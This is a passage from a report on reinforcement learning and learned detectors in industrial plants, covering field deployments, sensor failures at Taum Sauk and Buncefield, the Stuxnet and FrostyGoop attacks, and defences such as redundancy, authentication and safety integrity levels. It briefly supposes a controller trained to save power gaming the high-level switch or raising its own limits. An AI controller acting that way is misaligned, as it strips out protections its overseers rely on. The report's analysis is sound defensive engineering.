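where μ is the average of the ten forecasts for a quantity, σ is their standard deviation and u is the upper limit. It then usually picked the combination with the lowest forecast energy use, again after adding the standard deviation.

This is like keeping the top of the tank's forecast interval below the high alarm at 2.30 m. With a standard deviation of 6 cm, the software would reject a pump flow that it predicts would raise the level to 2.25 m, but keep one that it predicts would raise it to 2.20 m. The filter fails if all ten networks make the same mistake, which is quite possible because they learn from the same data.

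If no combination passed, or the AI exceeded a limit by more than the permitted amount, control went back to Trane's rules. The AI stayed within its limits about as often as the rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team had to work with Trane to loosen them. The building managers had never needed to write down their limits so exactly before.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two building tests as evidence for reinforcement learning but notes that they are field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller might be ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their core reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label matters less than it seems to, because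 both systems forecast the results of many actions, discard the risky ones and choose among the rest.

### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running public example is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials and formerly by JSR. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this, partly because rain and snow could suddenly upset the process.

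Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, reports that its reinforcement learning software ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The software set the valves directly instead of giving set points to another controller. The company trained it in a simulator built from the plant's design information, then checked its behaviour against past records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place. Throughout the run, all the product met the required standard and the staff only had to monitor the system.

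ENEOS formally adopted the software in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. According to Yokogawa (2023), the policy coped with changes of about 40°C in outdoor temperature and needed no replacement after maintenance work altered the plant. It cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level, and the related carbon dioxide emissions, by 40% compared with manual control. This figure does not cover the steam use of the whole plant.

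Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators spent six months reviewing the policy's recommendations and entering the accepted ones by hand before the policy took control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Sakura also said the company had deliberately kept conventional controllers on the loops they already handled well.

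All these accounts come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Four years of use suggests that the plant's owner finds the system worthwhile. But without a comparison like the alternating days in the cooling tests, an outsider can't tell how much of the 40% a well-designed conventional controller could have saved.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Newer projects are larger or more ambitious but have even less public evidence behind them. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated reinforcement learning agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Yokogawa, which supplied the system, the agents initially cut the use of both steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) by 10 to 15%, and electricity use by about 5%. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

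Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) describes a demonstration on PUR1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. A reinforcement learning model run from Idaho helped adjust an auxiliary control rod and smooth out small changes in power, while the reactor's own safety systems retained final authority. The organisations that built the system ran the experiment, and the announcement gives no figures for accuracy or duration.

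Other projects have not reached automatic control. Power Magazine reports that the oil company Aker BP plans to use AI for anomaly detection and scheduling on its Yggdrasil platforms, two of which will normally have no crew. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) tested a learned simulator on data from one treatment plant. The simulator helps operators compare possible actions, and they review the results before acting.

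*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports less favorable results from a field test. The study compared a learned policy with a rule-based controller on an energy system with heat storage and combined heat and power units, for 90 days in simulation and three days on the real equipment.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned policy, simulated | Rules, real | Learned policy, real |
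|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Security of supply, in kelvin (lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Carbon dioxide, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The policy cost 18% less than the rules in simulation but 4% more in the real test, where it also did much worse on security of supply. Three days are too few to show which controller is better over a year, but the simulator had been calibrated and its predicted savings still did not appear. Yokogawa also trained its policy in a simulator, apparently with more success, so good results at one plant don't guarantee good results at another.

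### Resetting a plant from six packet counts

A system can also act automatically on an inference about an intruder rather than a forecast of the process. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend a small industrial network with three supervisory computers and two PLCs that each control a water tank. The whole network, including the tanks, was emulated in software.

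The agent cannot observe the intruder. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts, which measure network traffic: a total, and one for each supervisory computer and each PLC. It can then do nothing, or reset one computer, one tank process or everything. A reset restarts the target and changes its address and login details, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt the plant.

The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about how far the intruder has got. After each set of counts, it updates the guesses and converts them into probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a tank has been corrupted. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty over time. Le and Stadler set the penalty at 10 for every 30 seconds that a tank is corrupted, 2 for resetting a computer, 3 for resetting a tank process and 12 for resetting everything.

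Those numbers determine how readily the agent interrupts the plant. The study's simpler comparison method resets a tank when the expected cost of corruption exceeds a threshold derived from the cost of a reset. If the threshold is 3, a 30% probability of corruption is enough, so the method would reset some tanks that are probably healthy. That may be sensible in a simulation, but in a real plant somebody has to justify the values 3 and 10, and the cost of a reset would depend on how full the tank was and how much water the town needed.

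To learn how to interpret the counts, Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days, while running attacks on the emulated network. Measuring how traffic depends on every combination of network state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or nearly a century, so they assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at the time.

In the final tests, the agent faced three types of attacker, with 20 runs of 50 minutes against each. Its total penalty came close to that of an agent with full knowledge of the network and the intruder. As expected, it did somewhat worse on the emulated network than in the simpler simulation used for training. The penalty combines intrusion damage and resets, so readers can't tell from a low total how often the agent reset a healthy tank.

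Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent has an important weakness, because it updates its guesses with a model that includes the attacker's behaviour, and a real intruder wouldn't supply one. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or against other kinds of attack, and they leave operational safety and trials on an industrial testbed to future work. Pogorelec suggests that plants could drop the automatic resets and show operators the probability that each computer has been compromised, which would turn the system back into an alarm.

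### Actions that change the data

A model that only monitors a plant can learn from the plant's records without affecting them, but once the model's output changes how the plant runs, the records partly reflect that output.

Even records from before the AI was installed can mislead it, because a conventional controller was already running the pump. Under the tank's proportional rule, the pump delivers more only when the level is lower. A model fitted to these records would associate each extra cubic metre pumped per hour with a level 1 cm lower. It would predict the level very accurately as long as the old controller ran the pump. But if engineers used the model to raise the level, it would recommend pumping less.

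Luo and colleagues ran into a version of this problem because Trane's rules had kept many settings constant throughout the historical data. The neural networks learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the other readings. Their forecasts were accurate but useless for choosing between settings. The wastewater study has the same limitation and warns that its simulator's responses are "learned associations, not causal guarantees".

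To deal with this, the cooling team changed one setting at a time in the model, for example by raising a water temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checked whether the predicted energy use moved as engineers expected. It also reduced the number of inputs so that the networks had to use the settings, even though this sometimes increased forecast errors. Finally, it trained only on data from periods of AI control and discarded the records from Trane's rules, although there were about ten times as many of them.

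The AI's own data were more useful partly because it experimented. In 5% of its decisions, it chose among promising actions, favoring those whose effects were uncertain. In the tank, the AI would occasionally change the pump's flow for reasons unrelated to the level, which would reveal that more pumping raises the level. Each experiment may waste some energy or bring the plant closer to a limit. Data also accumulated slowly, at about 300 records a day, but the building managers expected the AI to match the old rules within weeks.

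A successful action can also make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose the model correctly forecasts a level of 2.35 m, the controller slows the pump in response and the level stays at 2.00 m. The record now contains an apparent error of 35 cm. If the software retrains the model on this error, or adds it to the past errors that set the alarm threshold, the model becomes less likely to warn of the next real rise. The software therefore has to record each action and compare the result with a forecast that accounts for that action.

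A controller can also build a sensor's fault into its decisions. In one building, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer, where the water was supposed to be no warmer than 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, so that the main thermometer read 45°F. This saved energy, and Luo and colleagues count it as an improvement. But if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water 2°F above the limit until the AI adjusted.

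The KTH agent has a related gap in that its traffic model leaves out the agent's own actions. After the agent resets a PLC, the supervisory computers have to receive a new address and reconnect. If this changes the packet counts, the agent could mistake the effects of its own reset for signs of an intruder and reset something else. The tests don't establish how often that happens.

### When a false alarm stops the pump

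At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the tank's detector raises 144 false alarms in 100 days. If each one stops the pump and someone needs 20 minutes to check the tank and restart it, the pump is off for 48 hours in total. The level falls by 80 cm, to 1.20 m, during each stoppage.

Automatic action makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss that prompt action prevents in a real fault and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile if

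p × L > (1 − p) × C.

This detector raises about 160 false alarms for each real one, so L has to be at least 160 times C. If the false alarm rate were 0.001% and the detector still caught as many faults, L would only have to be 1.6 times C. An overflow that floods a street might cost 160 times as much as a brief pump stoppage on a quiet night, but not if the stoppage left the fire brigade without water.

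The calculation also assumes that stopping the pump fixes the problem, but whether it does depends on the fault. Stopping the pump prevents an overflow if the outlet has jammed, but if the level sensor has failed, it leaves the town drawing water from a tank that nobody is refilling. A large residual can result from either fault, so software that shuts the pump down every time will sometimes cause the shortage it was meant to prevent. Data centres have the same problem, because servers keep producing heat after the cooling stops. Google's local rules therefore keep the cooling running when operators end AI control.

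Plants that supply something essential may do better with a smaller automatic action that gives the operator time to check the alarm. Suppose the software cuts the pump's flow from 24 to 12 cubic metres an hour instead of stopping it. If the outlet has jammed, the water takes 25 minutes to rise from 2.00 m to the high-level switch, instead of 12.5 minutes at the normal flow. If the alarm is false, the level takes 15 minutes to fall to the low alarm, instead of 7.5 minutes with the pump off. Either way, the operator has time for the five-minute check of the flow meters before deciding whether to stop the pump or return it to full flow.

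## What happens when sensor readings are false or manipulated?

A faulty level sensor can make software stop a pump that a town needs. It can also keep a pump running into a full tank, and the operator won't notice if the screen shows the same false reading. In December 2005, two storage sites, one in England and one in Missouri, overflowed this way within three days of each other, though nobody had tampered with the sensors at either.

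### The Taum Sauk reservoir

The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir, usually at night, and released it through turbines when electricity demand was high. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so stopping the pumps in time was the only protection against overfilling. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) investigated the reservoir's collapse for the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*.

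Three pressure sensors hung near the bottom of the reservoir inside plastic pipes, and a PLC converted the pressure into a water level. When the owner, AmerenUE, installed a waterproof liner in 2004, it didn't bolt the pipes to the concrete, because bolts would have pierced the liner. The pipes came loose from their supports, and currents from the pumps bent them, which pulled the sensors upward. A sensor nearer the surface has less water above it, so the calculated level was too low.

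On 27 September 2005, staff found the water within 10 cm of the top of the wall, although the display put it about 30 cm below. One sensor read 30 cm higher than the other two, so staff dropped it from the average and added 12 cm to the result. That sensor may have been the most accurate of the three, since the water was higher than the average indicated. In October, staff saw that the pipes had moved, and they lowered the level at which the pumps would stop by 60 cm. By mid-December the error was about twice that adjustment.

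Early on 14 December, one pump stopped automatically and an operator stopped the other, as instructed, just short of its automatic limit. The display showed the water 1 m below the lowest point of the wall, but water was already pouring over the top. The embankment gave way, and about 5.4 million cubic metres of water escaped in 25 minutes. According to ENR's *Equipment Failure Possible Cause of Missouri Dam Breach*, the flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and injured his three children.

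Backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but the upper one was about 20 cm higher than the lowest point of the wall. An internal email suggests that staff had set the probes high so that waves wouldn't shut the pumps down unnecessarily.

A learned detector might have caught the loose sensors early. From August, the recorded level became erratic whenever two pumps ran, but only one of the operators Hendron and colleagues interviewed had seen anything unusual on the graphs. By autumn, however, the company needed a repair more than another alarm. Water Power Magazine quotes a finding by the staff of Missouri's utility regulator that the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable.

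### The Buncefield fuel depot

*Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazards in Britain, describes a pipeline delivering petrol into a tank at Buncefield, north-west of London, on the night of 10 December. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck and its reading stopped changing. All three of the tank's alarms depended on that reading, so none of them could sound, and the supervisors were used to waiting for an alarm before they acted. An independent high-level switch was also out of action because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position.

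Petrol began to spill at 05:37. The vapour exploded soon after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes cleared the fault by raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again. They didn't log the fault consistently, and the operations manager didn't know how often it was happening.

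Wen and Chen's tests on stuck electricity meters suggest that a forecasting model would not necessarily have done better. If a gauge sticks while a tank is filling steadily, the first forecast afterwards exceeds the stuck reading by only the amount the level normally rises between readings. That gap may be smaller than the model's ordinary error, and the model soon adapts to the flat readings.

### Stuxnet and the Lviv heating outage

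An attacker who falsifies readings can choose values that look normal. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that targeted the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the malware recorded normal sensor values and replayed them while it interfered with the equipment. The operators' screens, any alarm software and the plant's legitimate control program all received the recorded values.

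The extent of the damage from Stuxnet is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* finds that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. But these centrifuges also broke in normal use, at rates of up to 10% a year.

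Replay attacks are hard to detect because every value is a real reading, recorded while the plant was running normally. A detector that only checks whether readings look normal will miss them. Detecting replay requires evidence that the readings are current, such as a response when an operator makes a small, unscheduled change to a pump's speed.

False readings made a district heating system in Lviv, Ukraine, malfunction in January 2024. Attackers sent commands to the heating company's controllers, and *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, says these commands caused inaccurate measurements and malfunctions. The company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings, and Dragos says residents endured sub-zero temperatures for almost two days while engineers fixed the problem. Dragos assesses that the attackers "likely" used FrostyGoop, malware it discovered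 in April 2024.

The two cases required different responses. At Natanz, the readings concealed a change in the process, so the urgent task would have been to find out what the equipment was doing. In Lviv, the heating failed visibly, and the difficulty was restoring usable measurements to the controllers.

### Attacks on US infrastructure in 2026

Attackers have since manipulated the data on operator displays in several US sectors, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with CISA and other agencies in April and updated in July. In a few cases this activity disrupted operations and cost money.

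Attacks on water systems in several states followed in July. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 water systems that month, according to *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026). Only some of those systems had their operations disrupted, so the figure doesn't show how many operators saw false readings.

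ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises a November study of one Iran-linked group by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens. It has since moved on to changing control logic and faking the displayed values, which can be harder for operators to notice than a slogan. The targets included American water utilities and the British energy sector, and the controllers were reachable from the internet.

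Automation may also make such attacks faster. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in an isolated Booz Allen laboratory navigated unfamiliar industrial systems and moved physical equipment within minutes.

### Why learned detectors are vulnerable

A detector assesses a plant only from the data it receives. Research has shown that deliberately altered inputs can make a learned detector score an abnormal state as normal. False data in the training record can have a more lasting effect, because the model learns to treat it as normal operation.

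Faulty equipment can also corrupt training data without any attack. If AmerenUE had trained a model on Taum Sauk's readings from the autumn of 2005, it would have learned that erratic levels were normal when two pumps ran. Engineers therefore need to check the equipment as well as the data before they use a period's readings as examples of normal operation.

The risk is greater when the same model monitors and controls the plant. Suppose a model runs a tank's pump and checks its level sensor, which drifts until it reads 40 cm too low. The model adjusts the pump to keep the reading at 2.00 m, so its forecasts match the readings throughout, even as the real level rises to 2.40 m.

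A model that handles both control and monitoring is a single point of failure. A false input that leads it to pump too much also makes the result look normal. A mistake in retraining can degrade both functions, and an intruder who gains access to the model may be able to change both. A separate monitor helps only if it uses some different inputs. A second program that reads the same level sensor would receive the same false reading, just as Buncefield's three alarms all depended on one gauge.

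### Redundant and dissimilar sensors

The simplest defence is to measure the same quantity with more than one sensor. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong. With three, software can take the median, the middle value, which one bad sensor can't move far. The table shows what happens in the tank when the true level is 2.00 m and faulty sensors read 60 cm too low.

| Faulty sensors | Readings, in metres | Average | Median |
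|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One | 2.00, 2.00, 1.40 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Two | 2.00, 1.40, 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Three | 1.40, 1.40, 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

With one faulty sensor, a controller that held the average reading at 2.00 m would fill the tank to 2.20 m, while one that used the median would keep it at the right level. With two faulty sensors, the median is less accurate than the average, and the good sensor appears faulty because it disagrees with the others. Something similar may have happened at Taum Sauk in September, when staff discarded the sensor that disagreed.

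Identical sensors often fail together. Suppose each of three identical sensors has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. But if one in 20 of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a loose support, the chance that all three fail from that cause is 0.05%. Adding more identical sensors to the same support would barely reduce that chance.

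Engineers can avoid many shared failures by using sensors that work differently, or at least sit in different places. The tank could have a pressure gauge at the bottom and a radar sensor above the water. Silt could block the gauge and foam could disrupt the radar, but neither would affect both. The sensors also need separate wiring and controllers, so that an intruder in one PLC can't falsify both readings.

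Taum Sauk had a useful second gauge in the power plant below, which measured pressure in the pipe from the reservoir. In the first three months of 2005, its readings agreed closely with those of the reservoir sensors. On the morning of 13 December, it showed a water level 1.3 m higher than the sensors did, both when the reservoir was full and after the level had dropped by about 3 m. The second reading was taken 22 hours before the collapse.

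The plant didn't use this gauge to measure the reservoir's level during pumping, because the moving water changed the pressure. The gauge was also less precise because it covered a much wider range. But a check doesn't have to be as accurate as the sensor it checks. A gauge accurate to within 30 cm would have exposed an error of 1.3 m.

### Physical balance checks

A balance check compares a reading with what physics allows. For example, the tank's flow meters can be used to detect a drifting level sensor. On Taum Sauk's last night, the displayed level stayed flat for about 12 minutes after the second pump started, although two pumps should have raised it by about 60 cm in that time. Hendron and colleagues conclude that the sensors were probably rising as fast as the water. Simply comparing pumping time with the change in level could have triggered an alarm hours before the overflow.

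A similar check would have flagged the fault at Buncefield, where a petrol tank overflowed 152 minutes after its gauge stuck. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase. At that rate, about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have entered while the reading stayed the same. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed.

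But that check needs flow data, and the supervisors couldn't see the flow in this pipeline because another company controlled it. They didn't know that the rate had risen to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. A tank could also supply road tankers while it was filling, so calculating the level would have required the outflow as well as the inflow.

Replayed data can also pass a balance check. If an intruder replays the level and both flows from the same quiet hour, the readings are consistent because they were recorded together in a real tank. Engineers can add a measurement from outside the control system, such as the pump's electricity use from a separate meter, or send someone to measure the depth by hand. Even infrequent checks can be useful. If a tank normally takes hours to drift into danger, one manual reading per shift may be enough to catch a slow fault, but not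 a faster one such as a jammed outlet.

### Authenticated data

Many industrial devices accept any correctly formatted message without checking who sent it. Modbus, the protocol involved in the Lviv attack, dates from the 1970s, and a Dragos researcher quoted by The Record said it was not very secure.

Authentication lets the receiver check where a message came from and whether anyone has altered it. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key. The sensor uses the key to calculate a short code from each reading and sends the code with the reading. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the codes. If someone changes 2.40 m to 2.00 m on the way, the codes won't match. Each message also has to include a counter or a time, so that the receiver can reject an old reading that arrives again with its original, valid code.

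Authentication proves where a reading came from but not that it is true. The wrong readings from Taum Sauk's loose sensors would have passed authentication. Authentication also protects a reading only after a device has added the code to it. If an intruder controls the PLC that adds the code, the false readings will have valid codes. Authentication between the controller and the control room would therefore not have stopped Stuxnet, which falsified the values inside the controller. The code has to be added as close to the sensor as possible, which is difficult for older sensors that send only a varying electrical current.

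Plants also have to manage the keys. If a key expires and the receiver rejects every reading, the operator can no longer monitor the tank, just as if the sensor had failed. A plant needs to decide in advance whether to show such readings with a warning or discard them.

### One-way data transfer

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other, so there is no physical path back. A water company could send the tank's readings through a diode to a forecasting model in its offices or in the cloud, and an intruder there could not use that link to reach the pump.

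A data diode suits a model that only monitors the plant. A model that changes set points has to send commands back to the plant, so engineers must either run it on the plant's side of the diode or accept a two-way connection. Giving control to an external model therefore makes the plant less secure, even if the model's forecasts are excellent.

A data diode also gives the sender no confirmation that its data arrived. Software can number the messages so that the receiver can detect gaps, and send each one more than once. If the level sensor sticks, the diode still passes on the false reading. The diode protects the plant only if every other connection is equally restricted, because an intruder could bypass it through a forgotten remote-maintenance link.

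### A second, independent detector

A plant can also run two detectors with different forecasting methods, so that one may catch false readings that the other misses. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) tested this in simulation in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*. Their first detector forecasts each reading from equations that describe the plant. The second uses TimesFM zero-shot, with only the plant's recent readings as input. Both combine the residuals using Murguia and Ruths's covariance formula.

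The simpler test used a weight bouncing on a spring, with three sensors. In normal operation, TimesFM had a false alarm rate of 0.5%, compared with 2.8% for the model-based detector. At one score a minute, TimesFM would raise about seven false alarms a day and the model-based detector about 40. The model-based detector's threshold was meant to give a rate of 0.5%, so better tuning might close much of the gap.

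When the simulation replayed old readings from all three sensors, neither TimesFM nor the model-based detector raised a sustained alarm for the first 20 time steps. TimesFM then raised alarms consistently, but the model-based detector raised them for only three steps, which an operator could easily dismiss. TimesFM also detected manipulation designed to evade the model-based detector, which raised no more alarms than usual.

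The second test simulated a small power grid with 34 measurements. In all ten trials, TimesFM again detected manipulation that the model-based detector missed. Its false alarm rate was slightly too high, which Anand and colleagues attribute to the short stretch of clean data they used to estimate how the residuals vary together. They had 200 time steps from which to estimate the 595 distinct entries of the covariance matrix. A plant with hundreds of sensors would need a much longer clean record.

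In these tests the attacker didn't know about the second detector. Anand and colleagues also tested an attacker who could query it and had to evade both detectors. The attack's effect on the system's estimate of the weight's position and speed fell about 91-fold, from 0.637 to 0.007. The result is encouraging, but the team calls it preliminary because it comes from ten trials with one sensor and one search method. A more capable attacker might have a larger effect.

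These results seem surprising given those from SWaT, where TimesFM failed to detect long anomalies because they filled its context window. Anand and colleagues' detector doesn't add readings to the context while an alarm is active, so detected false readings can't become the basis for later forecasts. This may explain the different results, but neither study measured the effect of holding the context fixed. The studies also used different scoring, and the SWaT data came from a real plant.

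If the context is held fixed, a harmless but permanent change may keep the alarm on until someone resets it. Leaving flagged readings out of a record of past errors has the same drawback. Holding the context fixed also doesn't keep out false readings that change too slowly to trigger an alarm.

Engineers also have to decide how to combine the two detectors. If either can raise an alarm, there would be between 40 and 48 false alarms a day, based on the false alarm rates in the spring test and one score a minute. If both must agree, and their false alarms are independent, there would be about one every five days. But a plant that required agreement would miss the manipulation that only TimesFM caught. A reasonable compromise is to let either detector prompt a check by the operator and to require stronger evidence before the software acts on the pump.

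### Replacing a suspect reading with a forecast

The controller still needs a value after a detector flags a reading, so Anand and colleagues replaced the suspect reading with TimesFM's forecast. In 20 trials with a single, compromised sensor, this consistently gave a more accurate estimate of the weight's motion than the false readings did.

The simulated spring is unusually easy to forecast because it swings in a regular pattern and nothing disturbs it. A town's demand for water is less predictable. If the tank's one-minute forecast errors are independent and add up, their standard deviation grows from 3 cm after one minute to 15 cm after 25 minutes and 30 cm after 100 minutes, which equals the distance from the set point to the high alarm. A steady error also accumulates. If demand falls by 1 cubic metre an hour and the forecast doesn't reflect it, the real level rises by 30 cm in three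 hours while the substituted value stays at 2.00 m.

The danger is greater if the flagged reading was correct. Suppose the outlet jams and the level starts to rise. With the real readings, the tank's proportional rule would slow the pump as the water rose and stop it by 2.24 m, below the high alarm. But if the detector treats the unexpected rise as a sensor fault and the software substitutes a forecast of 2.00 m, the controller keeps pumping 24 cubic metres an hour. The water then reaches the independent high-level switch in 12.5 minutes, and only that switch can stop the rise.

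A false reading and a real emergency can both produce a large residual, so software needs other evidence before it discards a measurement. Replacing the suspect reading may be reasonable if readings from a second level sensor and the flow meters both contradict it, but if they agree with it, the process has probably changed. In the tank, a level calculated from the flow meters would be a better substitute than a forecast based only on past levels, because it would include the effect of the jammed outlet.

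Even a justified substitute should be temporary. Engineers could allow it for 25 minutes, the point at which two standard deviations of forecast error equal the distance to the alarm threshold, and then switch to the fallback. The operator's screen should mark the value as an estimate and show the original reading beside it. The data historian should store both, because a model later trained on the substitutes would be learning from its own forecasts.

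## What keeps a plant safe when the model is wrong?

No detector catches every fault, and a controller that acts on forecasts will sometimes act on a wrong one. Plants therefore have several safeguards, called layers of protection, and each should still work when the ones before it have failed.

### Four layers around the tank

Ordinary control holds the tank's level near 2.00 m. If it fails, an alarm sounds at 2.30 m and the operator stops the pump. If the operator doesn't respond, the high-level switch, which is the tank's safety instrumented system, cuts the pump's power at 2.50 m. Engineers could also add an overflow pipe at 2.70 m to carry surplus water to a drain. This physical relief needs no sensor, power or software, but the pipe has to be clear and wide enough for the 30 cubic metres an hour the pump can deliver. Taum Sauk's upper reservoir lacked this layer because it had no spillway.

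Removing the hazard is better still. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives the order of priority in the safety standard IEC 61508: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A pump too weak to lift water above 2.70 m would be inherently safe against overfilling, whatever command an AI controller sent.

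The failure probabilities of different layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller lets the water rise dangerously once a year, the operator misses one alarm in ten, the switch fails one time in 200 and the pipe is blocked one time in 100. Suppose also that a faulty level sensor causes half of the controller's failures. The table shows how often water would spill over the wall.

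| Layers that depend on the controller's level sensor | Spills over the wall |
|---|---|
| Controller only | Once in 200,000 years |
| Controller and alarm | Once in 36,000 years |
| Controller, alarm and high-level switch | Once in 200 years |

The figure of 200,000 years can't be taken literally, because a lightning strike or a careless maintenance crew can disable several layers at once. At Buncefield the high-level switch was independent of the gauge, but a missing padlock had put it out of action. The comparison between designs is more reliable than the totals. If the alarm already depends on the controller's sensor, connecting the switch to that sensor too makes a spill about 180 times as likely.

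The switch also needs its own software, or no software at all. If the AI controller and the switch's logic ran on the same computer, a single crash, bad update or intruder could disable both. A controller with permission to change the 2.50 m limit could raise it. Even without that permission, a policy trained only to save electricity might learn to pump at full speed whenever power is cheap and rely on the switch to stop the pump. The switch would then be part of ordinary control, and the pipe would be the only protection left if it failed.

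Cutting the power protects against overfilling but makes an empty tank more likely. In case the AI controller pumps too little, the town needs a separate function that starts a backup pump or hands control to the conventional rule when the water level is low.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sets a failure target for each safety integrity level (SIL). For a safety function that a plant needs no more than once a year, the target is the average probability that the function fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often, the target is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

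| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the tank's switch develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it every year. Each fault stays hidden for about six months, so the switch is out of action for half a year in every 100. The probability that it fails when needed is therefore about 1 in 200, which is within the range for SIL 2. For that rating, the standard also requires a disciplined process to prevent design mistakes.

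An AI controller can weaken this protection without changing the switch. If the water reaches the switch once in ten years, the switch fails to stop it about once in 2,000 years. If a new controller lets the water reach the switch once a month, the switch fails to stop it about once in 110 years, because the water usually reaches a broken switch before technicians discover the fault. Measured by failures per hour, the same switch now meets only the SIL 1 target. The nuclear regulators' turbine example, in which bad maintenance advice means the reactor's protection has to act more often, shows the same problem.

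Learned detectors fall far short of these targets. Hundman and colleagues' spacecraft detector missed 20% of known anomalies, and a safety function that failed that often would not reach even SIL 1.

Process plants mostly use IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to safety instrumented systems in their sector. HSE's alarm rule fits the standards' scale of safety integrity levels (SILs). A site that claims that an alarm and its operator reduce risk by a factor of more than ten is claiming SIL 1 performance.

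### Why learned models fit the standards badly

IEC 61508 works best when engineers can specify what a safety function must do, build it and check it against the specification. A learned model gets its behaviour from data instead. If the data leave out an important case, the model will probably be wrong about it, and ISO/IEC warns that further training can make this worse by favouring common conditions over rare, critical ones. In ten years of one-minute data from the tank, a single ten-minute jam would account for ten of 5.3 million readings. A model that keeps learning in service also drifts from the version engineers tested. According to TR 5469, mature safety standards didn't cover AI when the report came out, and some forbade its use.

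The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of the report, gives an example of classifying AI by its use.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions | A model decides when to cut the pump's power |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model checks the high-level switch for wear |
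| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model helps engineers write the switch's logic |
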